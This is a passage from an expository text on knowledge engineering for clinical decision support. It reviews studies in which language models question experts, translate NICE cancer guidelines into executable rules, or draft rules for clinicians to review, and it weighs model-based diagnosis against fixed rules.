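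The new users may also need different help. *Implementation of a Clinical Decision Support System for Antimicrobial Prescribing* (2024) examines the prospects for a system to guide antibiotic prescribing in West and Central Africa. The designers intended the system for physicians, so users must select a diagnosis before getting advice. A nurse in a rural clinic may need help with the diagnosis first. The system's usefulness also depends on whether local and national guidelines exist. Bacteria in different places resist different drugs, so a guideline from elsewhere may recommend an antibiotic that no longer works well locally. A country without its own guideline would need to write one first, and its few infectious-disease specialists would do most of that work.

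## Language models as interviewers, translators and sources of rules

A project that is short of specialist time can now give part of the work to a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer questions and write documents or code. Engineers can have the model question a specialist, turn a guideline into rules that a computer can run, or draft rules for a specialist to review. Each use leaves the specialist with a different job:

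| Use | What the model does | What the specialist still does |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning | Looks for contradictions and gaps in the specialist's statements | Supplies the statements and decides which objections are right |
| Translating | Turns guideline text into rules | Decides what vague wording means and checks the rules |
| Proposing | Drafts rules from what it learned in training | Accepts, corrects or rejects each rule, and notices what is missing |

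### Looking for contradictions

*Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) describes a program of the same name that builds a knowledge base by challenging what an expert says. The expert first asserts some statements about a subject and may deny others. A language model then looks for statements that conflict. The expert can withdraw one of them, reword it, or reject the objection. If the expert withdraws or rewords a statement, the program treats this as agreement that the statements conflicted and stores the conflict in the knowledge base. It discards objections that the expert rejects.

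Allen calls each proposed clash a tension and writes it as

Γ |∼ Δ

where Γ is a set of asserted statements and Δ a set of denied ones. It means that nobody can coherently assert everything in Γ while denying everything in Δ. Suppose the haematologist from the earlier examples asserts two things:

- A: A ferritin of 30 or more rules out iron deficiency.
- B: A woman with active rheumatoid arthritis and a ferritin of 70 may be short of iron.

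The model proposes A, B |∼ with nothing on the right, which means that nobody can assert both A and B. The haematologist agrees and adds "unless the patient has active inflammation" to A. A tension with statements on both sides of |∼ works like an if-then rule. If the haematologist accepts that nobody can assert "the ferritin is 9" and deny "the patient is short of iron", the program stores the inference from the first statement to the second. The haematologist doesn't have to write logic, and no engineer has to translate the answers.

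The model can also generate open questions about statements that leave something unclear. If its training text covered the effect of inflammation on ferritin, its questions might cover the exception even if the haematologist had asserted only A.

Allen argues that the bottleneck has lasted because engineers treat expertise as finished content to be extracted. Musen made much the same complaint in 1989, but wanted a model that approximated how the specialist solves problems. Allen's aim is more modest, since the knowledge base records only what the expert has stated and defended. The professor in Minnesota who invented plausible methods for students could have defended them consistently through an entire dialogue. Someone would still have had to compare them with the professor's decisions about real patients to find out whether the professor used them.

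### A dialogue about a web standard

Allen's test covered PROV-O, a web standard for recording where data came from. The expert had co-edited the family of specifications that includes PROV-O, and no clinician took part. The model drew ten statements from a 350-word section of the standard and raised seven challenges. By the end, the expert had 19 statements in place and had accepted nine inferences between them.

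Six of the seven challenges matched problems that the standard's designers had debated, according to a later history based on 8,820 emails and other records. The model had therefore asked sensible questions about a very short text. But the expert already knew about these debates, and the model's training text may have included published accounts of them. At one point the expert withdrew a statement after remembering that another document dealt with the matter. Allen describes this as "not quite an instance of discovery" and says the test did not examine whether Elenchus can reveal something new to an expert. Allen does not report how long the session took.

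Allen also ran a reasoning program on the finished knowledge base. None of the 34 possible inferences between the results of different challenges held, and Allen took this as confirmation that the challenges had dealt with separate issues. This is weak evidence, because the knowledge base contains only the inferences that the expert accepted, plus a ban on asserting and denying the same statement. Any inference that had not come up in the dialogue was therefore bound to fail.

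The same strictness would cause trouble in medicine. In the anaemia program, one rule infers iron deficiency from low ferritin, and another calls for a search for bleeding when there is iron deficiency. Elenchus could store both inferences, but its reasoning program would not join them unless the expert had also accepted the combined step. A stored inference also would not automatically hold when another fact was added. That is useful when the new fact is arthritis, but the inference would also fail if the new fact were the patient's eye colour. Someone would have to decide which inferences a program may combine and which facts it may ignore.

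An expert can filter out the model's bad objections in a few minutes. Allen considers missed objections more serious. If neither the haematologist nor the model thinks of inflammation, nothing in the dialogue will show that it is missing.

### Translating cancer guidelines

In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), a team in London, used Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to translate guidelines from NICE, which publishes clinical guidance for England and Wales. They gave the model the sections on diagnosing and staging pancreatic and lung cancer, and clinicians checked the results.

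The model worked in three steps. It listed the medical terms in the text, such as "weight loss" and "CT". It then listed the relations the rules would need, such as a patient having a symptom or a doctor considering a scan. Finally, it combined the terms and relations into rules in a logic language. In plainer English, one of them reads:

*If the patient is at least 60, and has lost weight, and also has recently developed diabetes, pain in the back or abdomen, or any of four digestive symptoms such as vomiting, then consider an urgent CT scan.*

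The model produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Three clinicians independently compared each rule with the original text, using a version in stiff but readable English.

On average, they rated 54.8% of the lung-cancer translations completely correct. The result for pancreatic cancer was better, but that test was easier because the team had given the model six worked examples, all from the pancreatic material, and at least one covered a recommendation it then had to translate. The lung-cancer result is therefore a better guide to how the method would perform on a new guideline. Asking the model to write the lung-cancer rules in a single step gave 58.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

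The model rarely invented content. Most of the faulty rules left something out, in some cases the word "urgent". Incomplete rules counted as "still clinically effective" on the clinicians' rating scale, which seems generous when the missing word indicates how quickly a doctor should investigate a possible cancer. The model also had trouble with the order of events, and consistently failed to represent an instruction to offer a scan before draining the bile duct.

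People make these mistakes too. In one of the team's own worked examples, "aged 60 and over" became "older than 60", which would exclude a patient who had just turned 60. The model's rule for the same recommendation had the correct limit.

Gupta and colleagues then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions written by oncologists. The model turned each description into facts, and a separate program applied the rules. Their patient-by-patient results add up as follows:

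| Recommendations for the 20 patients | Number |
|---|---|
| Should have appeared | 77 |
| Appeared correctly | 59 |
| Missed | 18 |
| Appeared wrongly | 7 |

The program therefore found 77% of the right recommendations, and 89% of those it made were right. The 77% is inflated by one recommendation that applied to every patient and that the program always found. Without it, the program found 39 of 57, or 68%. Another recommendation applied to seven patients, and the program missed it every time. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the errors to wrong or missing patient facts. If a single fault caused all seven misses, an engineer could have corrected them all by fixing it.

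The logic language also treats anything missing from a patient's record as false. Some rules apply only to patients without jaundice, and the program would apply them to a patient nobody had checked for jaundice. A clinician has to make sure the record distinguishes "no" from "not known".

### How much checking the translations received

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to write rule code on a larger scale. Much of the source material was already laid out as decision trees, which leave less to interpret than ordinary guideline text. The lung cancer rules came from American and Chinese treatment guidelines.

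| | Gupta and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the rules | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Source | NICE guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer | 493 decision trees, and guidelines for nine lung-cancer situations |
| Number of rules | 40 and 56 | Not given |
| Who checked them | Three clinicians | The researchers |
| Completely correct as drafted | 54.8% for lung cancer | Not given |
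| Hours spent on review | Not given | Not given |

Lu and colleagues checked the code against the guidelines and ran it on examples, but they acknowledge that this was not independent clinical validation. Neither team counted the hours its reviewers spent. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a future study compare the time and effort of manual and automatic conversion.

Three clinicians rating each of the 96 NICE rules would make 288 ratings. At five minutes per rating, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would need a combined 24 hours, slightly more than Blue-Box's residents spent on all their work for 200 rules. One clinician could rate them all in eight hours, but the three sometimes disagreed about whether a rule was correct. This rough estimate leaves out the time needed to repair faulty rules, which would be considerable if nearly half of the 96 needed repair.

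Software can do some of the checking. *MedGuideX* (2026) describes a method in which a model extracts each recommendation with its target population, condition, action and exceptions, turns it into a decision tree, and then turns the tree into a small program. The last checks confirm that the program runs and agrees with the tree. They would catch a coding error but could miss an error in the tree itself, such as the omission of the word "urgent". The method also discards recommendations that contain no concrete action or do not fit the form of a rule. This keeps the rules well formed, but it could remove advice that depends on judgement, such as when to watch and wait.

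None of these methods supplies the details a guideline leaves undefined, such as the test and level that define "significant inflammation". The model has to either leave a gap for the haematologist to fill or make up a value, which is worse because the rule then looks complete.

### When the specialist only reviews

A model can also draft rules without a guideline. An engineer describes the subject and the decisions the system has to support, then asks for rules with their exceptions and published evidence. The specialist accepts, edits or rejects each rule, and the engineer runs the accepted ones on test patients. In Lu and colleagues' procedure, models also drafted and people reviewed, but the models worked from supplied guidelines and were not meant to add clinical content.

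The approach makes good use of the specialist if D'Agapeyeff was right that nearly everyone is better at criticising rules than creating them. A draft might also include the exception for inflammation, which a haematologist could easily forget to mention but would recognise at once.

Whether using a language model to draft rules saves time depends on how long the rules take to review. If a haematologist can judge each rule from memory in three minutes, 200 rules take ten hours. If the haematologist has to look up the evidence, at 20 minutes a rule, they take about 67 hours. A model can supply references, but someone has to confirm that they exist and support the rule.

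Reviewers also miss things. If a share e of N draft rules is faulty and the reviewer catches a share d of the faults, the number left is

N × e × (1 − d)

For 200 rules and a reviewer who catches 80% of the faults, this gives:

| Share of drafts that are faulty | Faulty rules | Left after review |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 90 | 18 |
| 20% | 40 | 8 |
| 5% | 10 | 2 |

The top row is close to the share of lung-cancer translations that clinicians in Gupta and colleagues' study did not rate completely correct. Better models should move projects down the table, but a reviewer who has approved 50 good rules in a row may read the next one less carefully. If the catch rate fell to 40%, six of the ten faulty rules in the bottom row would remain. An engineer could measure the catch rate by planting a few known errors among the drafts.

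The table also covers only the rules that the model wrote. A reviewer who reads 200 sensible rules may not notice that another is missing, and novices at Nottingham had shown that sensible-looking rules are easy to produce. It would be safer to ask the haematologist about several difficult patients before showing them the draft, so that the model's list does not limit what they think of.

### Does the bottleneck disappear or move?

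Those who argue that language models remove the bottleneck point to how much medical knowledge is already in print. Myers's contributors spent two to four weeks reading for each disease profile, and a model can read the same articles far faster. It can also write the rules, which used to take most of an engineer's time. On this view, projects needed specialists mainly because nobody could read and formalise the literature quickly enough, which models can now do.

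The opposing argument is that the work moves to checking, which needs the same scarce experts, and that models cannot learn tacit knowledge from text because nobody wrote it down. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, lists "tacit experimental understanding" among the areas where human scientists remain ahead of machines. King is writing about laboratory science and does not test this claim, but a clinician's bedside skill may be similar.

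The claim about tacit knowledge is too strong, because specialists have recorded a great many of their decisions even if they never wrote down how they made them. Published cases and patient records contain both the findings and the diagnosis, and work on rule induction in the 1980s showed that a program can derive rules from such pairs without anyone explaining the diagnoses. A language model may pick up similar patterns from its training text.

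Other knowledge is absent. Few records explain why a doctor decided to wait, or describe how ill a patient looked from the end of the bed. Some of the missing knowledge could be stated explicitly but had never been published, such as the figures behind INTERNIST-1's evoking strengths. A model asked for these figures would have to estimate them, much as Myers did, and a reviewer would have no source to check the estimates against.

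The translation studies fit the second position better. The models produced rules with almost no human labour, but Gupta and colleagues still consider expert review necessary for safe use. Models have greatly reduced the engineer's share of r, the time per rule in the sum introduced earlier. They may have reduced the specialist's share too, but nobody can say by how much without recorded review hours.

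### Diagnosis without a rule base

In all three uses, the goal is a set of rules. A hospital could instead ask a model for the diagnosis. The best-known evidence for this approach comes from Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which announced the results of a study in the journal *Science*.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses a simulated panel of clinical experts. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system first decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination. It then chooses tests, considers the results and orders more if necessary, revising its hypotheses as it goes. MYCIN also asked questions, but people had written the rules that determined what it asked.

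The study used simulated cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

The system scored 80% on a separate set of more typical emergency cases, while physicians scored 47%. A version designed to limit the cost of tests still scored 81% on the hard cases.

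These are large differences. INTERNIST-1 had only matched the treating doctors on difficult published cases. But the physicians in Microsoft's study were generalists working alone, and a hospital would normally send such a patient to a specialist or a team. The study therefore does not show that the system is better than the specialists whose knowledge earlier projects tried to capture, or that using it would improve patients' outcomes. Microsoft plans to test the system with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

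The results still weaken the case for building a large diagnostic knowledge base by hand. A hospital that wanted help with puzzling illnesses would find it hard to justify another 50 person-years of writing disease profiles when a model can already diagnose such cases well. But many expert systems do a different task. ONCOCIN, for example, applied a treatment plan that doctors had already agreed on, and Microsoft's study did not test how reliably a model does that.

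### Following an agreed policy

Lu and colleagues tested fixed rules and a language model on the same facts about patients with lung cancer, including the cancer's stage. Each had to choose which of nine treatment situations applied, such as the period after successful surgery. The researchers compared these choices with the treatment plans that the patients' own clinicians had written.

| How the choice was made | Exact agreement with the clinicians |
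|---|---|
| Model given only a list of the situations | 38.3% |
| Model also given the guideline's rules word for word | 59.5% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 58.3% |
| The same, with nine worked examples as well | 35.4% |
| Fixed rules run by a program | 79.9% |

The model often failed to follow the rules it was given, and extra reasoning did not make it as accurate as the fixed rules. When Lu and colleagues counted only whether the choice fell in the right broad group, the model with step-by-step reasoning matched the fixed rules at 94.2%, so its errors were mainly in the finer distinctions.

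This result is weaker evidence for rules than it first appears, because Lu and colleagues tested only small models. GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the rules but were not tested against them, and they might have followed the guideline much more accurately than the small models did. On another set of questions, where the guideline often allowed several options, the full system with fixed rules beat the best alternative by less than half a percentage point.

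Rules have other advantages, even when they do not beat the strongest model. They always give the same advice for patients with identical records, and they let a doctor trace a mistake to the step that caused it. Lu and colleagues describe a patient whose small lung tumour surgeons had removed, and who had cancer in one nearby lymph node and a mutation that a particular drug targets. Their system recorded each fact, calculated the stage, selected treatment after surgery and recommended the drug. If the advice had been wrong, a doctor could have seen which of those steps had failed. MAI-DxO was wrong on about 52 of its 304 hard cases, and its users could read its reasoning but could not open a rule and correct it.

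Local control may matter most to clinics in places unlike those where most medical text is written. If a common antibiotic stops working in one district, a pharmacist can change one rule and know which patients the change will affect. Writing the new policy into a model's instructions is easier, but Lu and colleagues' small models often failed to follow rules they were given word for word.

However, a rule that is repeatable and easy to inspect can still be wrong, as the contradictory hepatitis rules from Ethiopia were. Rules also cover only the situations their builders thought of, whereas a language model can at least attempt an answer for a patient whom no rule fits. Someone also has to maintain the rules and resolve conflicts between them.

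Hospitals can have a model read the patient's notes and fixed rules apply the policy, as Lu and colleagues did. For the woman with arthritis, the model would find the inflammation in her notes, and a rule would apply the ferritin cut-off that the hospital's haematologist had approved for such patients. This depends on the model reading the notes accurately. When Lu and colleagues replaced the structured facts with a free-text summary and let the model judge the stage, the same rules identified the right situation only 24.7% of the time, down from 67.0% with the full system. Even after approving every rule, a haematologist would still need to check the facts the model extracted for a sample of real patients.
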